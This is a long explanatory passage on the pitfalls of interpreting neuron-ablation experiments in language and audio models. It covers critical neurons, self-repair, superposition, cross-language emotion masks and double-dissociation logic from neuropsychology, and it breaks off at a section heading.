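Masking just a few critical neurons can ruin a model's performance on every task. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a 30-token passage, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. In the three models of about 70 billion parameters, random masks of up to 1,000 neurons raised perplexity only gradually.

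The count of neurons, over 1.1 billion in the 72B model, includes far more than hidden-layer coordinates. Most of the critical neurons were near the beginning or end of the network, in the matrix that converts the hidden layer back to the width of the residual stream.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the critical neurons work as a unit, because perplexity stays nearly normal until the whole set is off and then jumps. They report that masking one of them alone does little. But for their curves, they added neurons to the masked set in a fixed order and stopped searching at the first large rise in perplexity. The curves would look the same if the last neuron were critical by itself and the earlier ones irrelevant. Masking only the last neuron would distinguish the two explanations.

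Ji and colleagues used a different selection rule and more controls. They ran each model on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 90 "keystone neurons" out of more than a million, including channels in attention blocks. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on two of the four benchmarks.

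| Intervention | Neurons | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 |
| Keystone neurons set to zero | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Keystone neurons set to their average over a response | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Each keystone neuron replaced with a random one from the same layer and matrix | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 90 | 70.6 | 48.6 |
| Random neurons from one type of matrix set to zero | 90 | 70.2 to 71.8 | 45.0 to 49.8 |
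| Neurons with the largest weights set to zero | 90 | 67.6 | 29.5 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 14,272 | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 144,064 | 0 | 0 |

The number of neurons, the type of matrix and the size of the weights don't explain the collapse. Two other replacements for the neurons' activations had the same effect as zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs these neurons' exact activations at each token. But they took the averages from individual prompts and didn't search for the best constant, so spoofing may still account for part of the damage. They also didn't compare the keystone neurons with other neurons that make equally large contributions, so the amount removed could be the main cause.

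An accuracy of zero on multiple-choice questions is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, deactivating 126 keystone neurons also reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Qwen3-8B could still predict text fairly well, so "collapse" can mean the loss of very different abilities.

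Masks for emotions or cultures contain thousands of neurons and could easily include a few critical ones. LAP is especially likely to select critical neurons because it favours neurons that are active on everything. MAD and ConAct should select fewer, provided the critical neurons fire about equally often for all classes. Critical neurons may explain why LAP's masks reduced Audio Flamingo 3 to guessing on every emotion. Researchers could test this by identifying the critical neurons, removing them from the masks and repeating the ablation.

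### Self-repair

The opposite error occurs when later parts of the network compensate for an ablated part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer while holding the outputs of all other layers fixed. They also measured each layer's total effect by replacing its output with values from other prompts and letting later layers respond.

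In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after ablation.

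At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, can't be the cause of this compensation because the model was trained without it.

Both reactions can make the effect of an ablation small, so we can't tell from a small effect alone which one happened. If a component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first component removes both contributions and lowers the score by 0.3, which accurately measures the first component's net contribution. If a backup instead becomes active only after the ablation and adds 0.7, the score also falls by 0.3, even though the ablated component had been contributing the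 full 1.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers of models from several families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablation improved the prediction. By a rough measure, normalisation alone made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

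A few neurons often did much of the remaining repair. When researchers ablated one late attention head in Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final feed-forward layer offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens they examined. But the repairing neurons varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens, so researchers can't simply compile one list of backup neurons and add it to a mask.

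Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair may be a by-product of how transformers build an answer. If several heads can do the same job, the first may do it and leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is complete. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. They also caution that some apparent self-repair may be an artefact of ablation, for example through its effect on normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* likewise questions whether apparent self-repair is real.

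*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related reaction in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2. This reaction emerged during training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

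This suggests that removing part of a layer's output also removes some of the correction it would have triggered. That would make the total effect smaller even without any backup. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern, so self-repair in GPT-2 must have another source.

All these studies concern attention heads or whole layers, so researchers can't use the 70 per cent figure to correct the measured effect of masking emotion neurons.

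### When either of two neurons is enough

A network can compensate for a missing neuron without any of its other parts changing. Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves the output at 1.

| Neurons switched off | a | b | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
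| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If two neurons are each sufficient to produce an output, researchers who switch them off one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the output comes entirely from those two neurons. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability test whether the output would have been different without some component, and so miss independently sufficient causes.

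The opposite happens if the output is min(a, b), the smaller of the two activations. Switching off either neuron lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to a drop of 2, but switching off both lowers it by only 1. Separate effects can therefore add up to more or less than the joint effect. In a model whose input they had disturbed, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent feed-forward layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

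Mueller also warns that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, which means the output may depend on b, and b on a, without the output depending on a. In a simple model of self-repair, b = 1 − a and the output is a + b. Changing b alone changes the output, but switching off a (from 1 to 0) raises b from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1. Showing that an anger neuron affects a later component, and that this component affects the answer, therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on the anger neuron.

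### What a small cross-effect means

Compensation can make both the self-effect and the self-cross gap misleading. Suppose a model recognises anger from neuron a alone, but recognises frustration from max(a, b). Neuron a responds to both emotions, somewhat more often to anger, so the selector puts it in the anger mask. Ablating a destroys recognition of anger but leaves recognition of frustration intact because b compensates. This looks like perfect selectivity, even though the intact model also used a to recognise frustration.

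A cross-effect near zero therefore shows that, under this ablation, the model doesn't need the masked neurons for the other class, though it may use them when they aren't masked. That may be enough for someone who wants to remove one ability and preserve the others, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model processes two emotions separately.

Differences in compensation alone can create a gap between a mask's measured effects on two concepts. Suppose a mask would lower accuracy on both anger and sadness by ten points if the rest of the network did not react. If later layers make up for 20 per cent of the loss on anger and 90 per cent of the loss on sadness, measured accuracy falls by eight points on anger and one point on sadness.

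Compensation can hide a cross-effect even when it offsets the same share of each loss. If the losses would be 10 points on anger and 4 on sadness without compensation, and later layers make up for 70 per cent of each, the measured losses are 3 and 1.2 points. A 1.2-point loss is hard to detect with 200 recordings per emotion, so researchers might report no effect on sadness.

Even when the rest of the network does not compensate, ablation can leave accuracy unchanged, because the model's answer changes only when another option overtakes it. If "sadness" scores 3 points above the next option and ablation lowers its score by 1, the model still answers "sadness". Classes that a model recognises by a wide margin can therefore appear unaffected. Changes in the answers' log-odds reveal these losses, although normalisation can also alter the log-odds.

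Small self-effects are equally ambiguous. The results for LLaVA in the culture study may be weak because the model stores the relevant information across many neurons, as Zhao and colleagues suggested, or because neurons outside the masks compensated for the deactivated ones.

### How to look for hidden dependence

The most direct test for redundancy is to switch off two sets of neurons together and compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

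interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

In the max example, the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. For emotions, researchers could apply the anger and frustration masks together and test the model on frustrated recordings. If the combined loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, the anger neurons may have been helping with frustration too. In the relation study, the model lost 78 facts only when two groups of neurons were off together, which shows that such interactions can be common.

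Researchers cannot test every combination of neurons. Five emotion masks form only 10 pairs, but the roughly 5,300 neurons in one of Qwen2.5-VL's culture masks form about 14 million. Larger ablations also push the network further from its normal states, so the extra loss from ablating two masks together may be due to accumulated damage. Researchers can check this by pairing the frustration mask with random masks that match the anger mask in size and layers. If the extra loss is specific to anger and frustration, the anger mask should produce a clearly larger interaction than the random masks do.

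Size sweeps can also find backup neurons, but only if the selector ranks them highly enough. In the max example, both neurons are active, so a larger mask may well include both. A backup that activates only when another component fails has a low firing probability in the unaltered model, so no selector based on that model's activity will find it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this problem for attention heads. Its method first ablates a primary set of heads, S, and then looks for heads whose own ablation now matters more than before. The researchers checked the candidates by freezing them. For a head u and a measure of performance m, they calculated

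repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u).

If performance falls when a neuron can't change its output in response to the ablation, that neuron had been compensating. The method's scores had a positive rank correlation with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on new prompts. Researchers could adapt this to emotion neurons by ablating the anger mask, running the recordings again and selecting the neurons that have become more active on angry speech. Different neurons can do the repairing on different inputs, so a single additional mask may still miss many of them.

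Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of later compensation. For a hidden-layer neuron n, the direct effect on the logit of an answer token is approximately

gₙ · vₙ · (wₙ · e) / S,

where e is the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit and S is the final scaling factor. Researchers can calculate this for every neuron and every class from unaltered runs. Neurons that push directly towards the correct answer on both angry and frustrated recordings would stand out, even if ablating them affects only anger.

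A neuron's direct effect doesn't include what it does through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though they had almost no direct effect. Many of the neurons that MAD and ConAct selected in the emotion study were in early layers. A neuron active during the recording also can't affect the answer directly, because the answer comes at a later token position and only attention can carry information there.

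The shuffled options in the emotion test add another obstacle, because a neuron that signals anger can't consistently promote the right number by itself. Other components have to look up which number currently stands for anger, so the neuron's direct effect may be close to zero even if the model can't recognise anger without it. Freezing only the components that compensate for the missing neuron would leave these indirect effects intact, but researchers would first have to identify those components, and some of them may also look up the number.

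## Neurons with several roles and classes that differ in more than the concept

Besides the damage that compensation hides, a mask can cause damage that researchers don't test for. In a matrix of five emotions, each mask is compared only with the other four emotions. Suppose a neuron in the anger mask also helps the model understand legal vocabulary. If the recordings contain hardly any legal terms, this second role affects neither the selection nor the test. The mask may make the model worse at understanding contracts, but the matrix won't show this because it has no column for contracts.

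Neuroscientists call a version of this problem reverse inference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the errors of brain imaging, where researchers inferred a mental process from activity in a brain system even though such systems can serve more than one function.

Four comparison classes are also a small sample. If a mask damages a tenth of everything a model can do, there is a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) that none of four randomly chosen comparison tasks will show the damage. It takes 29 tasks to bring this chance below 5 per cent. Other emotions are also not a random sample of tasks, and they mainly reveal neurons that several emotions share.

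### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. It distinguishes this from mixed selectivity, a response to a combination of variables. A neuron that fires only for angry speech by women would have mixed selectivity but only one role.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, models encode more features than their hidden representations have dimensions. The features must then share neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features if each feature is a direction in the plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

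| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's row and adding the results, which gives 1 when only that feature is present. Setting neuron 1 to zero reduces this signal from 1 to 0 for feature A but only to 0.75 for B and C. If the detection threshold is 0.5, the layer misses every A but still detects every B and C. Neuron 1 therefore appears perfectly specific to A when measured by accuracy, although it helps encode all three features.

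Superposition occurs in small networks built to study it, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish that superposition causes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists rival explanations, such as redundancy due to noise in training, and notes that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. For ablation tests, the cause matters less than how common such neurons are and how much their extra roles affect the model.

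### The case that most neurons have one main role

Until recently, most interpretability researchers assumed that most neurons were polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they had misread the early evidence and used poor tools. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B now suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

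On this account, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role spreads to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

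A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The paper found that most neurons have a single role, or one role whose effects far outweigh those of the others, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role for tornadoes.

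*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in contexts that have little else in common, such as text about the password cracker John the Ripper and text about John the Evangelist.

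In the first reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) disputes how few neurons a model needs. The group applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest model, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

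### What this means for a mask of thousands of neurons

These findings make it less likely that a typical anger neuron also handles legal vocabulary, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole mask is specific.

A culture mask for Qwen2.5-VL-7B contains about 5,300 neurons, or 10,600 poles. If the proportions from Qwen3-32B held there, about 9,500 of the poles would have one main role each. But a mask for Bulgaria could consist of neurons with one main role each, such as Cyrillic signs, mountain monasteries, embroidery or yoghurt, and include none for Bulgaria itself. Ablating the mask would then also damage answers to questions about Serbian road signs or Greek monasteries. ConAct's 25 culture masks together contain a quarter of the neurons in the model's language part. The model also needs neurons for grammar, arithmetic and everything else, so a quarter of them can hardly be dedicated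 to 25 cultures. Most of the neurons in the masks must have another main role that comes up more often in one culture's questions.

A neuron with only one role isn't guaranteed to have small cross-effects, because unrelated topics can depend on that role. For example, ablating the "John" neuron could lower accuracy on both computer security and the Bible.

Even if both poles of a neuron are clean, zeroing its gate removes both and can therefore remove two roles. The evidence for clean neurons is also strongest for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. The selectors in the culture and emotion studies count every positive gate, however weak, so they may select a neuron for activity that hardly affects the model and has little to do with the neuron's main role.

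### Gender stereotypes and the meaning of "woman"

Damage is most likely on tasks that closely resemble the one used to select the neurons. For example, some words, such as "sister", have a gender as part of their meaning, while others, such as "nurse", have one only by stereotype. Several studies had tried to reduce gender bias by switching off the neurons behind stereotyped answers. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether this also damages the model's knowledge of factual gender.

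They built prompts of both kinds, in which the subject suggests a gender and the model must supply a matching word. "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:" tests a stereotype, and "The female person wished that" tests factual gender. They used only the stereotypical prompts to select neurons, using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Then they set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how the model divided its probability, in per cent, between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "person" or "they".

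| Prompts | Neurons switched off | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotypical | 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The stereotyped answer fell by 21 points on stereotypical prompts, which would look like a success if those were the only prompts tested. But the correct answer to factual prompts also fell by 12 points, and on 5.5 per cent of those prompts the model now ranked the wrong gender above the correct one, which it had never done before.

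The contrast between a loss of 21 points and one of 12 even overstates how specific the neurons are. On stereotypical prompts, nearly all the lost probability went to the neutral word. The expected gender was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before ablation and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, this ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. So the ablation halved the model's preference for the right gender over the wrong one where gender was a matter of fact, and barely changed the corresponding preference where it was a stereotype. (These are ratios of averages, and single prompts may behave differently.)

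StereoSet, an established test of stereotypes, would have missed the damage to factual prompts because it has none. On 104 of its sentences, the probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3 to 62.6 per cent, which was not a significant change. Comparison with geography or arithmetic might not have revealed the damage either.

Veloso and Schütze also found overlap between circuits, small sets of connections that by themselves reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for guessing gender from stereotypes also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun. Circuits transferred somewhat better between prompts that required the same kind of answer, for instance from one set of "male or female" questions to another. Some of the shared damage may therefore come from neurons that promote gendered words whatever the reason for using them.

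### Cues that accompany a concept

The second limit on specificity is that the classes differ in more than the concept. Angry recordings differ from sad ones in loudness, speed and choice of words, and perhaps in speaker and microphone distance. Selection uses only firing probabilities, so it favours the neurons that best separate the classes, whichever of these differences they respond to.

Suppose a neuron responds only to loudness. It fires at 60 per cent of token positions in loud recordings and 10 per cent in quiet ones. If 80 per cent of the angry recordings are loud, and 20 per cent of the recordings for every other emotion, its firing probabilities are

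anger: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50
others: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The loudness neuron's margin of 0.30 is larger than the 0.25 of a neuron that responds to anger itself and fires at 45 per cent of positions in angry recordings and 20 per cent elsewhere. The model may well use loudness to recognise anger, so ablating the loudness neuron can produce a real self-effect, but it would still be wrong to call it an anger neuron.

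Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't help, because the loudness neuron's margin stays at 0.30 however many there are. The problem disappears only if the comparison changes, for example to loud recordings alone. In those, the neuron fires at 60 per cent of positions for every emotion, so its margin is zero.

### Emotion neurons in twelve languages

Changing the language is a demanding test because it varies the words, the sounds and often the customs for showing emotion. In their twelve-language study, Zhao and colleagues tested four audio-language models on five classes: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. They selected neurons separately in Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu, using ConAct and masks of 0.5 per cent. They used French, German, Persian and Russian only for testing.

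They compared masks for the same emotion by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Most values were below 0.10, and the highest were about 0.16. Two masks of equal size with a similarity of 0.10 share 18 per cent of their neurons. This is a small overlap for two sets of supposed anger neurons, but two random masks of this size would share only 0.5 per cent.

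To find out how much of a neuron's response to emotion is common to all languages, the researchers split each firing probability into parts:

P(language, emotion) = m + u(language) + b(emotion) + γ(language, emotion) + noise.

Here m is the neuron's average activity, u is a general rise or fall in one language, b is the effect of an emotion in every language, and γ is the effect specific to one emotion in one language. If a neuron fires at 30 per cent of positions for anger and 10 per cent for sadness in Polish, but at 20 per cent for both in Urdu, then b is +5 points for anger and −5 for sadness, and γ is 5 points up or down in each of the four cells. The language-independent share is the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and γ, with a correction for noise, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.59. The researchers computed it for neurons that stood out when they pooled all the languages.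 This selection favours neurons that behave consistently across languages, so the share is probably lower for masks from a single language.

The ablation results show that masks also work in languages other than their own, even though masks from different languages have so few neurons in common. The table gives the self-cross gaps in percentage points. The own-language and other-language columns are averages of the published results for the eight languages used in selection.

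| Model | Language-independent share | Own-language mask | Other-language masks | Best single mask, four new languages | Combined mask, four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.43 | −4.9 | −3.7 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.52 | −11.0 | −9.5 | −15.0 | −19.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.59 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.30 | −5.1 | −3.4 | −6.8 | −7.9 |

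A mask from the same language, and even from the same collection of recordings, produced a gap only 1.1 to 1.7 points larger than masks from other languages, and in MiniCPM the gap was no larger. In Kimi-Audio, the English, Italian and Urdu masks all produced gaps of about −21 points on Persian. So neurons that respond only to the peculiarities of one collection cannot account for most of the selective damage.

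Such different masks could have similar effects for several reasons. Each emotion may involve many more neurons than fit into a mask of 0.5 per cent, so that a different selection of them ranks highest in each language. Beyond the top of the list, the neurons' scores did agree somewhat between languages, with rank correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM. Alternatively, the few shared neurons may cause most of the damage. One check on this is a mask the researchers built from neurons that scored well even in their weakest language. Averaged over all twelve languages, it was stronger than every single-language mask in Audio Flamingo 3, but it was much weaker than the best of them in Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM and had no selective effect in Qwen2.5-Omni.

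Response bias is a third possible explanation, because the models chose from the same English emotion names whatever language they heard. The transfer between languages rules out many accompanying cues as explanations, but it does not rule out a bias against one of those names.

The combined mask ranks neurons by their average standardised score across all eight languages, minus a small penalty for variation between languages. Large penalties made the masks worse, and the largest made them no better than random masks because they selected neurons that were consistent but weak. Adding recordings from a single language stopped helping after about 50 per emotion, whereas leaving any one language out of the combined mask tended to reduce the gap. This pattern would be expected if each collection had its own cues that only other collections can average out.

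### One collection per language

The study cannot tell whether those cues belong to the languages. Each language is represented by one collection. The English recordings are podcast excerpts, for example, and the Italian ones are simulated emotions from a crowdsourced project. If λ is a neuron's peculiarity in a language and ρ its peculiarity in a kind of recording, the data show only the sum:

γ = λ + ρ.

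Zhao and colleagues found that the similarity of γ between languages tracked whether the speech was acted or natural at least as closely as it tracked how related the languages were. They therefore interpreted their results as differences between collections. Researchers need at least one language with both acted and natural recordings to separate the effect of language from the effect of speech type. The earlier emotion study moved masks between English collections, which changes the recordings but not the language.

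Classes can also differ in difficulty, and this distorted the comparison between emotions. Anger, happiness and sadness showed the largest gaps but had lower language-independent shares (0.41 to 0.43) than neutral speech (0.52 on average) and fear (0.50), so their large gaps do not show that their neurons are the most universal. Accuracy on fear could not fall far because the models recognised only 1 to 25 per cent of the fearful recordings. MiniCPM answered "neutral" so often that it got 99 per cent of the neutral recordings right and almost none of the fearful ones. Only 36 correctly classified recordings of fear were available for selecting its neurons, and none of them were in Arabic or Polish.

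Grammar offers a more encouraging example. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for learned features, rather than neurons, that represent grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Many features served the same grammatical concept in many languages. Ablating only these shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers that read the concept from the model's activations to near chance across languages. The researchers could also use the features to selectively change the grammar of a translation. Languages mark the plural with different endings and words, so a feature that works in many of them probably doesn't track a particular spelling. Number and tense also have fairly clear definitions, whereas one collection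 may label as "sad" what another labels "neutral".

### Tests for other roles and other cues

An easy first step is to check what else the neurons in a mask respond to. Researchers can run the model on a large, varied sample of text or audio and inspect the inputs that activate these neurons most strongly. If several anger neurons respond strongly to contracts, the test should include legal questions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given such a description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Automated descriptions of this kind make it feasible to search thousands of neurons for second roles.

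Testing a mask on unrelated tasks reveals general damage and unexpected roles of the masked neurons. For an anger mask, these tasks could include transcribing speech, identifying the speaker, answering factual questions and predicting ordinary text. Tests on classes close to anger, such as frustration, contempt, sarcasm and cheerful shouting, are more informative because these classes are harder to leave unaffected. Researchers should report near and distant classes separately, because including the distant ones lowers the average cross-effect.

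Matched pairs control for cues that accompany the concept. If each speaker says the same sentence angrily and calmly into the same microphone, wording, speaker and equipment cannot separate the classes. Loudness still can, because it is part of how people express anger. Researchers can equalise the volume or, better, test loud and quiet recordings of each emotion. Masking loudness neurons should mainly impair recognition of loud anger, and might improve recognition of loud joy if the model had been mistaking it for anger. Masking neurons for anger itself should impair recognition of quiet anger too. Similarly, recordings in which the words and the voice disagree, such as good news in a furious tone, can separate neurons for vocabulary from neurons for tone.

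Researchers can use matched pairs to select neurons, to test a mask, or both. Selecting on matched pairs keeps many neurons that respond to accompanying cues out of the mask. Testing an existing mask on matched pairs shows whether its effect depended on such cues, so researchers can also use them to check masks from earlier studies.

New datasets and new wordings test for cues that were overlooked when the classes were matched. Datasets are most useful when they differ from the original in several respects and the design crosses those differences, for example by including both acted and natural speech in each of two languages. Wording matters in the question and the answers as well as in the input. Lin and colleagues replaced emotion names with synonyms when selecting neurons. The test can do the same by offering "furious" instead of "angry" as an answer, or it can ask which of several situations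 best fits the speaker's mood. If a mask's effect disappears under the new wording, the mask was acting on the original word.

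## What a selective pattern implies about how the model is organised

If an anger mask still damages only anger after tests with new wordings, quiet voices and neighbouring emotions, one might infer that the model has a component for anger. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, have argued about this kind of inference since the 1950s. In their studies, patients correspond to masks and tasks to evaluation classes.

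### Single and double dissociation

Here are two invented patients, with their scores as a percentage of normal performance:

| | Telling objects apart by sight | Telling objects apart by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40 | 95 |
| Patient B | 95 | 45 |

Patient A's scores alone show a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is not. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber warned in 1955 that such a result might only mean that sight is more vulnerable than touch to the same damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This does not imply separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, point out that many people can walk but can hardly run, although both use the same legs and lungs.

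Patient B makes this explanation much less likely. If sight were just the harder task, damage severe enough to impair touch should impair sight even more. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation and required the two patients to have injuries in different places.

Teuber was asking two questions, which Davies calls localisation and dedication in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Localisation is whether other brain areas also matter for sight, and dedication is whether the area being studied also matters for anything else. In a matrix of masks, the column for anger bears on localisation because it shows which masks damage anger, and the row for the anger mask bears on dedication because it shows what else that mask damages.

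The method has overturned theories. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events but could still repeat six digits. This fitted the theory accepted at the time, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about KF, he said that this pattern was theoretically impossible. Because of the two cases, psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

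### Crossed results from a single system

Shallice showed that some double dissociations can still come from a single system. Suppose that recognising anger and recognising sadness depend on the same resource. Performance on sadness falls in step with the resource, while performance on anger holds up until the resource is nearly gone and then collapses. The sadness mask happens to do mild damage and the anger mask severe damage:

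| | Resource left | Anger, % of original accuracy | Sadness, % of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Sadness mask | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Anger mask | 20% | 10 | 20 |

Each mask does more damage to its own class than to the other, so both self-cross gaps are negative (−25 for sadness and −10 for anger). The problem is visible in the columns, where sadness loses 80 points with the anger mask and only 30 with its own. Averaging over the whole matrix also hides it, because the additive model of mask strength and class fragility doesn't hold here.

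Shallice therefore compared the two patients on each task. Patient A must do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other. Likewise, performance on each class must drop more under that class's own mask than under any other mask. A single resource can't produce this pattern if having more of it never makes performance on either task worse.

Tang and colleagues' language masks for LLaMA-2 70B meet this requirement, but only narrowly for French, because the Spanish mask damaged French almost as much as the French mask did.

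The requirement doesn't help when one quantity improves one task and worsens the other. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that draws spirals or loops by repeatedly computing

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1)).

The network draws a spiral if λ, the strength of its feedback, is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. Many units share the calculation, and each has the same small influence on both tasks. Suppose the network uses λ = 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5 per cent lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can still draw spirals but not loops. Damage that strengthens the feedback by 5 per cent has the opposite effect. Changes to a single number therefore produce a complete double dissociation.

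Response bias can also produce a selective pattern. If masking the "anger" neurons makes a model less likely to answer "anger" rather than "sadness", and masking the "sadness" neurons makes it more likely, accuracy on each emotion falls most under its own mask, even if the model has no separate detectors for the two emotions.

### What Dunn and Kirsner's stricter pattern can show

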